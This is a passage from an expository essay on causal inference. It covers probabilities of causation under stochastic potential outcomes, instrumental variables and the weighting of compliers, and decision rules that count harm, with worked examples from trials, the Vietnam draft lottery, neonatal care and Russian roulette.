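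The reply works if the list of causes includes chance events that happen after the treatment. Suppose that each patient recovers if and only if a certain atom decays in time. The drug doesn't affect when the atom decays, but it lets the patient wait longer, which raises the chance of recovery from 0.4 to 0.6. Anyone who would recover without the drug would then also recover with it, so the probability of necessity is 1/3. A model that leaves out the time of decay wrongly gives 0.6.

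In Russian roulette with a choice of two guns, Gelman and Mikhaeil treat a player's two potential outcomes as independent, which is reasonable because each gun would need its own spin. The important question is therefore whether the same chance event would have occurred under the other treatment, and for most drugs nobody knows the answer.

An example in Beckers's own paper shows that independence does not follow from completeness alone. Suppose X is a whole number from 1 to 100, two effects both equal X, and the cause is described only as "40 or less" or "more than 40". If X is 40 or less, each effect has 40 possible values, but the two effects are certain to match. They are still perfectly correlated even though the description names their only common cause. Beckers therefore gets independence by also limiting his theory to models in which this does not happen.

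The other problem concerns weak treatments, because the formula 1 − p_i(0) doesn't contain p_i(1). If a pill raises everyone's chance of recovery from 0.4 to 0.401, the probability of necessity is 0.6, the same as for a drug that raises it to 0.9. But if the pill leaves the chance at exactly 0.4, we would normally remove it from the list of causes. Beckers's rule then keeps the patient's actual recovery when we imagine the pill away, and the probability of necessity drops to 0. A defender can say that a pill with any effect might have set off a different run of chance events in the body. Even so, the probability of necessity is a poor measure of how much a pill helped someone, and Omar's doctor should tell him both his chances as well.

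Beckers holds that only the outcome under the treatment received is real. He treats the other outcome as independent so that it has no influence on the answer, and he calls this independence an "artificial artefact" of the way we write the model rather than a fact about patients.

### Limits on the chances

Researchers who don't know each patient's chances can still work out which values are possible. Watson and Beckers (2026) prove in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* that, without further assumptions, the fixed and stochastic models allow exactly the same joint distributions of the treatment and the two potential outcomes. All of Tian and Pearl's limits therefore also hold in the stochastic model. In the invented trial, the probability of necessity is between 1/3 and 1 in either model.

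But the stochastic model allows assumptions that would make no sense if every chance were 0 or 1. One is that no patient is ever certain to recover or certain not to. Suppose that every chance in the trial, with or without the drug, is between 0.1 and 0.9. Since the average of p_i(1) is 0.6, the probability of necessity is

(0.6 − mean of p_i(1)p_i(0)) / 0.6

and the trial leaves only the mean of the product unknown. That mean is largest when patients who do well with the drug also do well without it. The mild and severe patients are such a case. Their mean product is (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.1) / 2 = 0.33, the highest possible within these limits, so the lowest probability of necessity is 0.27/0.6 = 0.45.

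The mean product is smallest when patients who do well with the drug do badly without it. Suppose that 62.5% of patients have a 0.9 chance with the drug and a 0.1 chance without it, and that the remaining 37.5% have the reverse. The averages are again 0.6 and 0.4, and the product is 0.09 for everyone. The highest probability of necessity is therefore (0.6 − 0.09)/0.6 = 0.85.

| Every chance is between | Probability of necessity |
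|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0.33 to 1 |
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.45 to 0.85 |
| 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.53 to 0.73 |
| 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.6 |

The interval narrows because we assume both limits on the chances and independence between each patient's two outcomes. With the limits but without independence, the interval would again be 1/3 to 1, since patients who all have chances of 0.6 and 0.4 could still have any of the three mechanisms in the table of mixtures. Watson and Beckers acknowledge that overly tight limits can exclude the true answer, and that the data can rule out only some of the wrong limits. They suggest reporting the interval for a range of limits, as in a sensitivity analysis.

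They tried the method on a dataset of 48,842 adults, asking whether a university degree causes an income above $50,000. They fitted a stochastic model in which age affects both education and income, then removed age from the data to make it a hidden confounder. In the fitted model, every chance lay between about 0.12 and 0.88. Imposing that limit narrowed the interval for the probability of necessity from 0.34 to 0.07, and the interval still contained the true value. They call the limit optimistic, because real confounding is more complicated than a single split at age 45. The test also could not check the independence assumption, because the model that supplied the true value assumed independence.

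### When the treatment lowers nobody's chance

The assumption that a treatment does no harm means different things in the two models. In the fixed model it means that nobody would recover only without the drug, which makes the probability of necessity in the invented trial exactly 1/3. In the stochastic model, the natural version is that the drug lowers nobody's chance of recovery. Watson and Beckers show that the lower limit is then the same as in the fixed model, but the upper limit is higher, at 2/3 for the invented trial. The upper limit is reached if 20 patients are certain to recover with the drug and certain not to without it, while the other 80 have a 0.5 chance either way. The drug doesn't change the chances of those 80, but if their two outcomes are independent, a quarter of them would recover with it and not without it.

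Watson and Beckers apply this assumption to a treatment decision. In their example, 49% of patients in a trial recover if given a treatment and 21% recover if not. In a separate study where patients choose for themselves, 70% take the treatment and 40% of those recover, while 47% of the others recover. Scott Mueller and Pearl have proposed that doctors should consider a treatment's average effect and also the probability that it harms a patient, meaning that the patient would recover only without it. Under one version of their proposal, doctors recommend treatment only if benefit is more than three times as probable as harm. The probability of benefit minus the probability of harm equals the average effect, 0.28, so this condition is met if the probability of harm is below 0.14.

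The trial alone leaves this undecided, because the probability of harm could be anything from 0 to 0.21. The second study narrows the range by showing how people who chose treatment differ from people who declined it. Of all patients, 21% would recover if nobody were treated. People who declined treatment and recovered make up 14% of all patients, so the other 7% must be people who chose treatment. Since 70% of patients chose treatment, 0.07/0.70 = 10% of them would have recovered without it. By the same reasoning, 70% of the people who declined treatment would have recovered with it. Treatment could therefore harm at most 10% of those who chose it and 30% of those who declined it, or 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.16 of all patients.

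| What we use or assume | Probability of harm | Does the rule recommend treatment? |
|---|---|---|
| The trial only | 0 to 0.21 | Undecided |
| The trial and the second study | 0 to 0.16 | Undecided |
| Also, the treatment lowers nobody's chance | 0 to 0.115 | Yes |
| Also, the treatment never harms anyone | 0 | Yes |

The assumption about chances settles the decision without requiring anybody to have a fixed response. The data are compatible with it, since the recovery rate among people who chose for themselves, 42%, lies between the trial's 21% and 49%, but they don't show that it is true. In the worst case, the harm that makes up the 0.115 comes entirely from patients who have the same chance of recovery with or without treatment, and whose independent draws happen to come out better without it. Watson and Beckers accept that a threshold chosen for fixed response types is stricter than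 intended when harm includes bad luck of this kind.

### Compensation when individual risks are uncertain

Watson and Beckers credit the lower limit of 1/3 to Robins and Greenland, who worked out the probability of causation under individual risks in one of their 1989 papers. The legal question is whether someone with a disease should be compensated for an exposure that may have caused it. Suppose 60 of 100 workers exposed to a chemical develop a rash, and 40 would have developed one without the exposure. The relative risk is 1.5, so a court that requires a relative risk above 2 would compensate none of the workers.

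If all the workers had the same risks and their two outcomes were independent, each of the 60 would have a 0.6 probability of owing the rash to the chemical. Since that is more probable than not, a court that knew this could award full damages to all 60, although the chemical added only 20 rashes. A scheme that instead paid each worker in proportion to the probability of necessity would pay for the equivalent of 36 rashes. The extra 16 equal the number of workers who would have had a rash without the chemical but happened not to get one with it, and the company's payment is not reduced for them.

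If the company paid each of the 60 a third of the damages, the total would equal full damages for the 20 added rashes, and no assumption about joint outcomes would be needed. But this differs from the "but for" test, because the company would be paying for the increase in risk and not for the rashes that would otherwise not have occurred.

Better records of the workers' prior risks may help more than choosing between the schemes. If half of the workers have sensitive skin, with risks of 0.9 and 0.7, and the other half have risks of 0.3 and 0.1, the relative risk is only about 1.3 for the sensitive workers but 3 for the others. Under its rule, the court would then compensate the 15 others who have a rash, which is right on any assumption about joint outcomes because their probability of necessity is at least 2/3. It would refuse the 45 sensitive workers with a rash, whose probability of necessity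 is 0.3 if the two outcomes are independent and could otherwise be anywhere from 0.22 to 0.33.

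## Compliers and instrumental variables when responses are random

So far, every patient in the invented trial has taken whatever the lottery assigned. In many studies, though, a lottery decides only what people are offered, and they choose whether to take it. Suppose the lottery offers the drug to 50 of the 100 patients. Of these, 40 take it and 10 don't. Of the other 50, 15 get it from their own doctors. The recovery rates in the two arms are still 60% and 40%.

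The difference of 0.2 is now the effect of being offered the drug, which understates the drug's effect on people who take it. Comparing patients who took the drug with patients who didn't would bring back confounding, since the sickest patients may be the most eager to take it. But the lottery is still useful as what economists call an instrument, because it changes who gets the drug, is unrelated to how people would do with or without it, and affects their outcomes only through it.

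### The average effect among compliers

Let T_i(1) be 1 if patient i would take the drug when offered it and 0 if not, and let T_i(0) be the same for a patient without the offer. If both are fixed, there are four groups:

| Group | T_i(1) | T_i(0) | T_i(1) − T_i(0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliers | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Always-takers | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Never-takers | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defiers | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The offer can change a patient's outcome only by changing whether the patient takes the drug. Its effect on patient i is therefore

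[T_i(1) − T_i(0)] × [Y_i(1) − Y_i(0)]

This is the drug's effect for a complier, minus the drug's effect for a defier, and zero for everyone else. Averaging over all patients gives

difference in recovery rates = (share of compliers × their average effect) − (share of defiers × their average effect)

The offer also changes how many patients take the drug:

difference in uptake = share of compliers − share of defiers

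If there are no defiers, the difference in recovery rates divided by the difference in uptake is the average effect among compliers. Imbens and Angrist (1994) proved this result in *Identification and Estimation of Local Average Treatment Effects* and named the quantity the local average treatment effect. In the trial, the offer raises uptake from 30% to 80%, so the ratio is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. Thirty percent of patients are always-takers, 20% are never-takers and 50% are compliers. The drug raises the compliers' recovery rate by 40 percentage points.

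The ratio doesn't measure the effect on the other half of the patients. As *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) explains, researchers never see always-takers without the treatment or never-takers with it, so they need further assumptions to say anything about the effect on either group.

If there are defiers, the ratio can be negative even when the drug helps everyone. Suppose that 60% of patients are compliers, for whom the drug raises the chance of recovery by 0.1, and the other 40% are defiers, for whom it raises the chance by 0.3. The offer then changes the recovery rate by 0.06 − 0.12 = −0.06 and uptake by 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so the ratio is −0.3. Imbens and Angrist therefore assume monotonicity, which means that the instrument never moves two people's uptake in opposite directions.

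They describe monotonicity as fundamentally untestable, so researchers have to argue for it case by case. It is plausible when patients decide whether to accept an offer, but much less so when chance determines which of two officials screens an applicant to a social program. Official B may accept more people than official A overall and still reject some whom A would have accepted, and those applicants are defiers.

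### The draft lottery

The United States held five draft lotteries during the Vietnam War. Each lottery gave every birth date a random number from 1 to 365. Later in the year the Defense Department announced a ceiling (195 in 1970, 125 in 1971 and 95 in 1972), and the military could draft only men whose numbers were at or below it.

Many of these "draft-eligible" men never served, partly because half of all registrants in 1970 failed the examination before induction. Other men volunteered even though the lottery had not made them eligible. Men with poor prospects in civilian work were probably more likely to enlist, so a simple comparison of veterans and nonveterans could attribute low earnings to military service when they had other causes. To avoid this problem, *Lifetime Earnings and the Vietnam Era Draft Lottery* (Angrist, 1990) used draft eligibility as an instrument for military service.

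Eligible and ineligible men earned about the same before their lotteries. Afterwards, eligible white men born between 1950 and 1952 earned less, typically by 2 to 3%. In 1981, those born in 1950 earned $436 less on average than ineligible white men of the same age, with a standard error of $211. Angrist divided the earnings gaps by the difference in the shares who served and estimated that white veterans were earning about 15% less in the early 1980s than they would have without serving, about the same as losing two years of civilian work experience. A 2 to 3% gap from eligibility and a 15% loss from serving imply that eligibility raised the share who served by very roughly 13 to 20 percentage points.

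For nonwhite men, the differences by eligibility were rarely larger than their standard errors. Angrist, Chen and Song (2011), in *Long-Term Consequences of Vietnam-Era Conscription*, followed earnings through 2007 and found that white veterans no longer had a substantial earnings penalty by the early 1990s. They also found no effect on employment or disability.

In the 1990 paper's model, military service had the same effect on every man. Four years later, Imbens and Angrist reinterpreted the estimate as the average effect on compliers, the men who would have served with a low number but not with a high one. These include men who got low numbers and then volunteered, hoping for better terms than draftees received. They don't include men who would have enlisted whatever their number. Angrist suspected that service hurt those men's careers less.

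### Patients who belong to no group

As with the Vietnam volunteers, the usual proof assumes that each person belongs to one of the four groups. Suppose Raj has a 0.6 chance of taking the drug if it is offered and a 0.4 chance if it is not, and his decision depends on his mood and what his friends say that week. If his decisions are a matter of chance, he belongs to none of the groups, and "the average effect among compliers" is an average over a group whose membership is not fixed.

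Dawid and Didelez (2012) make this objection to all methods that sort people by how they would respond to each assignment. Their title, *Imagine a Can Opener*, comes from a joke about a mathematician stranded on a desert island with only tinned tuna, who solves the problem by imagining a can opener. In their view, statisticians do the same when they treat a patient's group as a characteristic that existed before the trial.

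Dawid and Didelez describe two views of whether groups such as compliers are real. An economist might regard people as ideally rational agents with settled preferences. Anyone who knew a person's preferences and circumstances could then predict the response to either assignment, identify the compliers in advance and study them. An experimental psychologist would reply that people often don't react the way they said they would. If the psychologist is right, Dawid and Didelez say, it doesn't make sense to ask which group someone belongs to.

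This objection is convincing against treating "complier" as a fixed trait of a patient. It is less damaging to the ratio itself, which can be calculated from recovery and uptake rates alone. But it leaves open what the ratio measures if there are no compliers.

Group membership can also be unclear for a reason other than chance. *Instrumental Variable Estimation When Compliance is not Deterministic* (Small, Tan and colleagues, 2014; later version in *Statistical Science*, 2017) points out that many instruments come in several versions. Some studies compare two kinds of painkiller by using the doctor's previous prescription as an instrument, because it indicates which kind the doctor prefers. In an example from the paper, Dr. X would give Dave the newer kind and Dr. Y would give him the older kind. Both doctors would give the newer kind to Carol and the older kind to Alice. If Dr. X has just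 seen Carol and Dr. Y has just seen Alice, Dave is a complier, because he gets the newer kind from the doctor who last prescribed it. If Dr. X has just seen Alice and Dr. Y has just seen Carol, Dave is a defier, although nothing about him has changed.

Judges are a similar case. Several studies use the random assignment of cases to strict or lenient judges as an instrument, but a judge's decision may depend on the time of day. One study found that judges granted about 65% of parole applications just after a food break and almost none just before one. By contrast, Oregon's 2008 lottery for places in its Medicaid program gave every winner the same opportunity to enroll, and Small and colleagues think the four groups are well defined there.

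Many statisticians continue to treat people's decisions as fixed, as *Randomization-based confidence sets for the local average treatment effect* (2024) does.

### Degrees of compliance

In Lin's model, people's decisions to take the treatment are also a matter of chance. Let π_i(1) be the chance that person i takes the treatment if offered it, and π_i(0) the chance without the offer. The person's degree of compliance is the difference:

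c_i = π_i(1) − π_i(0)

Raj's degree is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. The degree can be anywhere from −1 to 1. Lin redefines a complier as someone with a positive degree and a defier as someone with a negative one. Someone with a degree of zero, whom the offer doesn't influence, is an "indifferent-taker". This category includes fixed always-takers and never-takers, as well as a person who has a 0.5 chance of taking the treatment with or without the offer.

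The proof is short. Write e_i for the individual effect, p_i(1) − p_i(0). As under a random treatment rule, a person's overall chance of recovery with the offer is

π_i(1) p_i(1) + [1 − π_i(1)] p_i(0) = p_i(0) + π_i(1) e_i

Without the offer it is p_i(0) + π_i(0) e_i. The offer therefore changes the person's chance of recovery by c_i e_i, and their chance of taking the treatment by c_i. Averaged over N people, the difference in recovery rates is (1/N) Σ c_i e_i and the difference in uptake is (1/N) Σ c_i. Dividing one by the other gives

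ratio = Σ c_i e_i / Σ c_i

which is an average of the individual effects, weighted by degree of compliance. If every chance is 0 or 1, the weights are 1 for compliers and 0 for always-takers and never-takers, and we are back at Imbens and Angrist's result.

The algebra is the same as before, with probabilities in place of ones and zeros, but it doesn't involve a pair of decisions by the same person. Lin's causal diagram has the same arrows as the one Dawid and Didelez use for instruments. Lin's approach gives the ratio a meaning without the assumption they criticize, that each person has such a pair, although nobody can observe a person's degree of compliance on a single occasion.

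Besides the conditions that make the offer an instrument, the proof assumes that once we know who a person is, learning their decision gives us no more information about their prospects of recovery. This fails if Raj tends to take the drug on days when he feels worse. Defining the unit as Raj on a particular day would solve this, but his degree of compliance may then vary from day to day.

### A worked example

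Suppose Pia has a 0.9 chance of taking the drug if offered it and a 0.1 chance if not. The drug raises her chance of recovery from 0.2 to 0.7, and Raj's from 0.5 to 0.6. Half of a large population is like Pia and half is like Raj.

| | Pia | Raj | Population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the drug if offered it | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| Takes the drug if not offered it | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| Degree of compliance | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
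| Effect of the drug | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.30 |
| Recovers if offered the drug | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.605 |
| Recovers if not offered it | 0.25 | 0.54 | 0.395 |

A researcher would see recovery rates of 60.5% and 39.5%, and uptake of 75% and 25%. The difference in recovery divided by the difference in uptake is 0.21/0.5 = 0.42, which matches Lin's weighted average, (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1) / (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.42. The plain average of the two effects is only 0.30, because the weighted average gives Pia four times the weight of Raj, and the drug happens to help her more.

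The offer raises both people's chances of taking the drug, so neither is a defier in Lin's sense. But suppose we draw both of a person's decisions in advance, one for each assignment, and seal them in envelopes. If the draws are independent, the contents will look like this:

| The envelopes say | Pia | Raj | Population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes it only if offered it | 0.81 | 0.36 | 0.585 |
| Takes it either way | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.165 |
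| Takes it neither way | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.165 |
| Takes it only if not offered it | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.085 |

Now 8.5% of the population appear to be defiers. Most of them are people like Raj, who by chance would have taken the drug without the offer and turned it down with the offer. Imbens and Angrist's assumption that there are no defiers is false for these envelopes. The average effect among the apparent compliers is (0.81 × 0.5 + 0.36 × 0.1) / 1.17, or about 0.38, while the ratio is still 0.42.

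If each person instead has one hidden number that governs both decisions, nobody is an apparent defier. Pia is a complier with probability 0.8 and Raj with probability 0.2, and the average effect among compliers is exactly 0.42. So the meaning of "the effect among compliers" depends on how a person's two decisions are related, just as the probability of necessity depended on how the two outcomes are related. This relationship cannot be observed in any study. Lin's weighted average is the same in both cases.

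### What happens if there are real defiers

Lin points out that the proof never uses the assumption that there are no defiers. If the offer makes some people less likely to take the drug, the ratio still equals Σ c_i e_i / Σ c_i, as long as Σ c_i isn't zero. The same is true in the fixed model, where defiers have a weight of −1. But a weighted average with negative weights can lie outside the range of the effects it combines, as in the earlier example in which a helpful drug appeared harmful. Assuming there are no defiers rules out negative weights, so the ratio at least has the right sign when the treatment either helps everyone or harms everyone.

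Small and colleagues replace the assumption with a weaker one, stochastic monotonicity. It applies within groups of people who are alike in everything that influences both their treatment and their outcome, whether or not the researcher has recorded it. In each group, people encouraged by the instrument must be at least as likely to take the treatment as people who aren't. A group may include defiers in the fixed sense, provided it has at least as many compliers. Since people in the same group don't choose the treatment according to how much they would benefit, the defiers cancel some of the compliers without distorting the group's average effect.

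The ratio is then an average in which each kind of person is weighted by how strongly the instrument affects their treatment. If every person is a separate kind, the condition and the average are the same as Lin's. The main difference is that Small and colleagues keep the two potential outcomes of the standard model and loosen only the link between the instrument and the treatment, whereas Lin makes both steps random. Their version also allows the instrument to be only a sign of something else that affects the treatment, such as a prescription that indicates a doctor's preferences. *Nonparametric identification and efficient estimation of causal effects with instrumental variables* (2024) credits stochastic monotonicity to several groups of researchers and extends the result to more situations.

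Small and colleagues apply the method to 192,078 premature babies born in Pennsylvania between 1995 and 2005 to find out whether delivery at a hospital with a high-level neonatal intensive care unit saves lives. Mothers of high-risk babies are more likely to go to such hospitals, which makes the hospitals look worse than they are. The instrument is whether the nearest high-level unit is at most ten minutes farther away than the nearest low-level one. A mother's travel time depends on traffic and bus routes, and her choice depends on what her friends say about the local hospitals, so some women might well go to a high-level unit only if they lived farther from one. But among babies who are equally healthy before delivery, living nearby should make delivery at a high-level unit more likely.

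They estimate that high-level units prevent 6 deaths per 1,000 births, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.5 to 8.7. The proof doesn't need stochastic monotonicity, so they can also bound the error in the estimate if that assumption fails. Living nearby raises the share of deliveries at high-level units by about 40 percentage points. Suppose that 5% of babies are defiers and that the effects on babies whom the instrument pushes in opposite directions differ by up to 24.2 deaths per 1,000. The error is then at most (0.05/0.40) × 24.2, or about 3, so the units would still prevent between 3 and 9 deaths per 1,000.

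### Whom the estimate describes

The 6 deaths per 1,000 is an average over a weighted population of babies, not over any identifiable set of them. The researchers can still describe that population by estimating how strongly the instrument affects treatment for babies with each recorded characteristic. Babies born at 27 weeks or earlier are about 3% of all the babies but 2% of the weighted population, presumably because their mothers go to a high-level unit wherever they live.

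| Weeks of pregnancy | Share of all babies | Share of weighted population | Deaths prevented per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33–37 | 87% | 90% | 1.8 |
| 28–32 | 10% | 8% | 26.0 |
| 27 or fewer | 3% | 2% | 110.7 |

The units help the earliest babies most, so the estimate probably understates the average effect on all premature babies. If unrecorded differences between babies hardly matter, Small and colleagues estimate that average to be about 9 fewer deaths per 1,000. If such differences could make the effect between a third and three times as large, the average is between about 3 and 15 fewer deaths. If they could change the effect by a factor of five, the data don't rule out a slight rise in mortality from sending every baby to a high-level unit.

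The same approach works for Pia and Raj. If we know only that the largest and smallest effects differ by at most r, the plain average is within r × (1 − 0.5) of the ratio, where 0.5 is the difference in uptake. With r = 0.4, the plain average is between 0.22 and 0.62, which includes the true value of 0.30.

Whether 0.42 is useful depends on what a health service plans to do. If it plans to make the same offer to everyone, it needs the effect of the offer, which the trial measures directly as 21 extra recoveries per 100 people. The ratio means that there are 42 extra recoveries for every 100 extra people who take the drug, whatever we believe about compliers, and this helps the service decide whether the drug is worth its price. If the service could make everyone take the drug, it should expect only 30 more recoveries per 100 people than if nobody took it.

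The 0.42 applies to the original offer and may not hold for a stronger campaign. Suppose that reminders and home visits would raise Raj's chance of taking the drug from 0.6 to 0.9 and leave Pia's at 0.9. For every 100 extra people who took the drug, there would be only 10 extra recoveries, because the campaign would raise uptake only among people like Raj.

Critics object that the average effect among compliers describes people whom nobody can identify, and that policymakers usually care about everyone. Small and colleagues accept that the same objections apply to their weighted average. Following Imbens, they reply that researchers use instruments only when they can't run a trial in which everyone complies, and that it is better to report what the data show directly and then add assumptions to estimate the effect in the whole population. *Bayesian Causal Inference in Sequentially Randomized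 Experiments with Noncompliance* (2022) gives a more positive reason to study compliers, which is that they are the people an intervention can reach.

Dawid and Didelez agree that compliers, if they exist, could matter in a drug trial, because doctors can encourage patients to take a drug but can't force them. They see no such value in studies that use a gene as the instrument, for example to learn whether a risk factor causes a disease. A complier there is someone whose risk factor would change if her gene did, and nobody making health policy proposes to change people's genes. This is a good reason to ask who gets the most weight before using the ratio, and it applies equally to Lin's average. If a gene strongly affects the risk factor in some people, those people get the most weight, even if a future drug would work best in others.

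The weights are more useful for the draft. They are largest for the men whose chance of serving rose most when they drew a low number, so 15% is a reasonable starting point for compensating men who served because of the lottery, but a poor guide to how much serving in a volunteer army costs recruits.

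## Decisions that count harm to individuals

Many people think it is worse for a doctor to kill a patient than to fail to save one. Some statisticians and economists have tried to include this idea, which doctors know as "first, do no harm", in the calculations behind treatment decisions. A health service that followed their approach might turn down a drug that raises the recovery rate, because some patients would recover only without it. Whether this is sensible depends partly on whether such patients exist, which depends on whether each patient's potential outcomes are fixed.

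### Giving harm extra weight

Utility measures how good a result is for the decision-maker. In standard decision theory, the utility of a treatment depends only on what happens after the patient gets it. If a recovery has a utility of 1, the drug in the invented trial has an average utility of 0.6 per patient and the control 0.4, so the doctor should give the drug.

This utility gives 0 points both to a patient whom the drug failed to save and to one whom the drug killed. To tell them apart, the doctor needs a utility that depends on both of a patient's potential outcomes. Following work by Christy and Kowalski, Gelman and Mikhaeil score the drug relative to the control. The drug scores 0.5 for a patient who recovers only with it, −1 for a patient who recovers only without it, and 0 if it makes no difference.

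The invented trial doesn't determine the drug's score, because different mixes of patients fit the same results:

| Mix of patients | Helped | Harmed | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden number each | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| Two independent numbers each | 36 | 16 | 2 |
| As many harmed as possible | 60 | 40 | −10 |

If harm and benefit had equal weight, this problem would disappear, since the share helped minus the share harmed is always the average effect. If harm counts w times as much as benefit, the comparison is

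benefit − w × harm = average effect − (w − 1) × harm

and the unknown share harmed matters again. With w = 2, the doctor should refuse the drug if it would harm more than 20 of the 100 patients, and the trial allows any number from 0 to 40.

### Switching guns

Gelman and Mikhaeil test the scoring on Russian roulette. A player has a gun that kills with probability 1/6 and may switch to one that kills with probability 1/7. Suppose that each player has a fixed outcome with each gun and that the two outcomes are independent:

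| With the old gun | With the new gun | Probability | Score for switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives | Lives | 30/42 | 0 |
| Dies | Lives | 6/42 | 0.5 |
| Lives | Dies | 5/42 | −1 |
| Dies | Dies | 1/42 | 0 |

The average score for switching is 0.5 × 6/42 − 5/42 = −1/21, so under this scoring the player should keep the more dangerous gun. Gelman and Mikhaeil say this makes no sense. The scoring also favors whichever gun the player already has. A player who starts with the safer gun scores 0.5 × 5/42 − 6/42 = −1/12 for switching, and so should keep the safer gun.

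We could avoid the problem by going back to a utility that depends only on what happens, but that would abandon the principle of doing no harm. Gelman and Mikhaeil instead keep the asymmetric scoring and make the outcomes stochastic. Every player now has a 5/6 chance of living with the old gun and a 6/7 chance with the new one. The utility of each gun is the player's chance of living, and the scoring applies to the difference between these utilities:

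0.5 × (6/7 − 5/6) = 1/84

(Their text once gives the first chance as 1/6, a misprint for 5/6.) The score is positive, so the player should switch. The first calculation compared each player's two outcomes and then averaged over players, while the second averages over each player's luck before comparing. The new gun lowers nobody's chance of living, so the second calculation includes no harm.

### Snakebites and Social Security numbers

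In the snakebite case, each antidote fails only in people with a different genetic condition. If the two conditions are independent and everyone must get the same antidote, the probabilities are the same as in the roulette table, but each row now describes a kind of person. Switching to the second antidote would save six people in every 42 and kill five who would have lived with the first.

The score is again −1/21, but here Gelman and Mikhaeil don't find it absurd. They compare the decision to the trolley problem, in which someone must choose whether to kill one person to save several. One reason to keep the first antidote is that sacrificing some people for others reduces people's control over their own lives. This reason doesn't apply to the guns, because switching them sacrifices nobody in particular.

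The distinction is less clear from a patient's point of view. Someone who has just been bitten and doesn't know their genes faces a 1/6 risk of death with the old antidote and a 1/7 risk with the new one, and would presumably choose the new one. The objection to switching is stronger for the doctor, who would cause deaths that the old antidote would have prevented.

The company that must lose customers with Social Security numbers divisible by 6 or by 7 is harder to classify. Among any 42 consecutive numbers, six are divisible by 6 but not 7, five by 7 but not 6, and one by both, so the proportions match the roulette probabilities. Each customer's outcome is fixed, but Gelman and Mikhaeil would let the company treat it as chance because the numbers are irrelevant.

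So their choice between fixed and stochastic outcomes depends partly on what the utility is for. That is reasonable for a company that cares only how many customers it keeps. But calling outcomes stochastic sometimes reflects the company's decision to ignore certain differences between people, and those differences might matter to a loyal customer whose number is divisible by 7.

### Caring about what would have happened

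Gelman and Mikhaeil also object that utilities of this kind violate the axioms of classical decision theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out in the 1940s. Their theorem concerns gambles, meaning options with known probabilities of different results. It says that a person's preferences amount to maximizing an average utility if they meet four conditions:

- The person can compare any two gambles.
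- Preferences never go in a circle.
- If the person prefers one gamble to another, mixing the same third gamble into both doesn't change the preference (the independence axiom).
- Small enough changes in probability don't reverse a strict preference.

Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, reply that whether asymmetric utilities violate the axioms depends on how we describe the gambles. They can violate the axioms if we describe a gamble only by what actually happens. If we describe it by the decision and all of the patient's potential outcomes, any preference based on the average of such a utility satisfies all four. This fuller description separates a death that the treatment caused from one that it failed to prevent, and these are different results to someone who cares whether the patient would otherwise have lived.

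Koch and colleagues also argue that a verdict like the one on the guns can be reasonable in other cases. A judge must decide whether to release someone awaiting trial or demand cash bail, which may lead to detention. Suppose that 5/6 of people would avoid rearrest if released and 6/7 would if the judge set bail. If the two outcomes are independent, bail prevents a rearrest for about 14% of people and causes one for about 12%. A judge who gives more weight to the harms of coercion than to its missed benefits could reasonably prefer release, even though it leads to slightly more rearrests.

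This example is less convincing than it looks. The scoring gives 0 to the 30 people in every 42 who would avoid rearrest either way, although bail burdens them for nothing. Most people who object to bail in such a case would object just as much if it never caused a rearrest. Koch and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary utility can also favor the first option if it subtracts a penalty for using the second. For bail, any penalty above 1/42 of a rearrest would be enough.

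We can express the worry about needless bail more directly by giving the judge 1 point for each person who avoids rearrest and subtracting c points whenever the judge sets bail for someone who would have avoided rearrest if released. Release is worth 5/6 on average and bail is worth 6/7 − c × 5/6, so the judge should prefer release if c is greater than 1/35. This utility depends on what would have happened to people who got bail if they had been released, but we can calculate its average from just the rates of avoiding rearrest under release and under bail.

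It is an example of what Koch and colleagues call an additive utility, a sum of terms that each involve only one potential outcome. The average of a utility defined on potential outcomes usually can't be determined from the data alone. According to Koch and colleagues, Koch and Imai (2025) show in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss* that the average can be determined from the data for every possible population only if the utility is additive.

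With only two options, an additive utility always leads to the same choice as some ordinary utility. In this case, the ordinary utility gives 1 + c points for a released person who avoids rearrest and 1 point for a person who avoids rearrest on bail. With three or more options, additive utilities can express preferences that no ordinary utility can.

Counterfactual utilities can also describe how people actually choose. In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, most people preferred $3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of $4,000, but most also preferred a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. If utility depends only on the money received, the first choice means that $3,000 is worth more than 80% as much as $4,000, and the second means that it is worth less than 80% as much. Koch and colleagues show that a utility that includes regret at missing a better result can explain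 both choices, since someone who turns down a certain $3,000 and ends up with nothing would regret it greatly.

On a page of his blog headed *Survey Statistics*, Gelman accepts that counterfactual utilities can make sense as psychology but rejects them as a standard for how institutions should decide. In a 2026 blog post with the same title as the paper by Koch and colleagues, he says that he doesn't see the appeal of such utilities.

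Koch and colleagues have answered the charge of incoherence, but coherence is a weak reason to adopt a decision rule. They describe their theorem as an immediate application of the old one to a richer description of the gambles, and a richer description can make almost any concern consistent. For example, a company would also be coherent if it minded losing customers whose customer numbers are divisible by 7 more than losing others.

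### Averaging before comparing

Koch and colleagues' theorem requires only a joint distribution of the potential outcomes, so it applies whether those outcomes are fixed or stochastic. They argue that averaging before comparing gave Gelman and Mikhaeil a different answer for the guns, and that this step doesn't require stochastic outcomes. One could do the same for the snakebites by comparing the survival rates of 5/6 and 6/7.

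To average first, we need a formula that works for chances as well as for zeros and ones, and many formulas fit the same scoring. Let a be the player's outcome, or chance of living, with the old gun and b the same with the new one:

| Score for switching | When a and b are 0 or 1 | When a = 5/6 and b = 6/7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5(b − a) if b is larger, b − a if a is larger | 0.5, −1 or 0 | 1/84 |
| 0.5 if b is larger, −1 if a is larger | 0.5, −1 or 0 | 0.5 |
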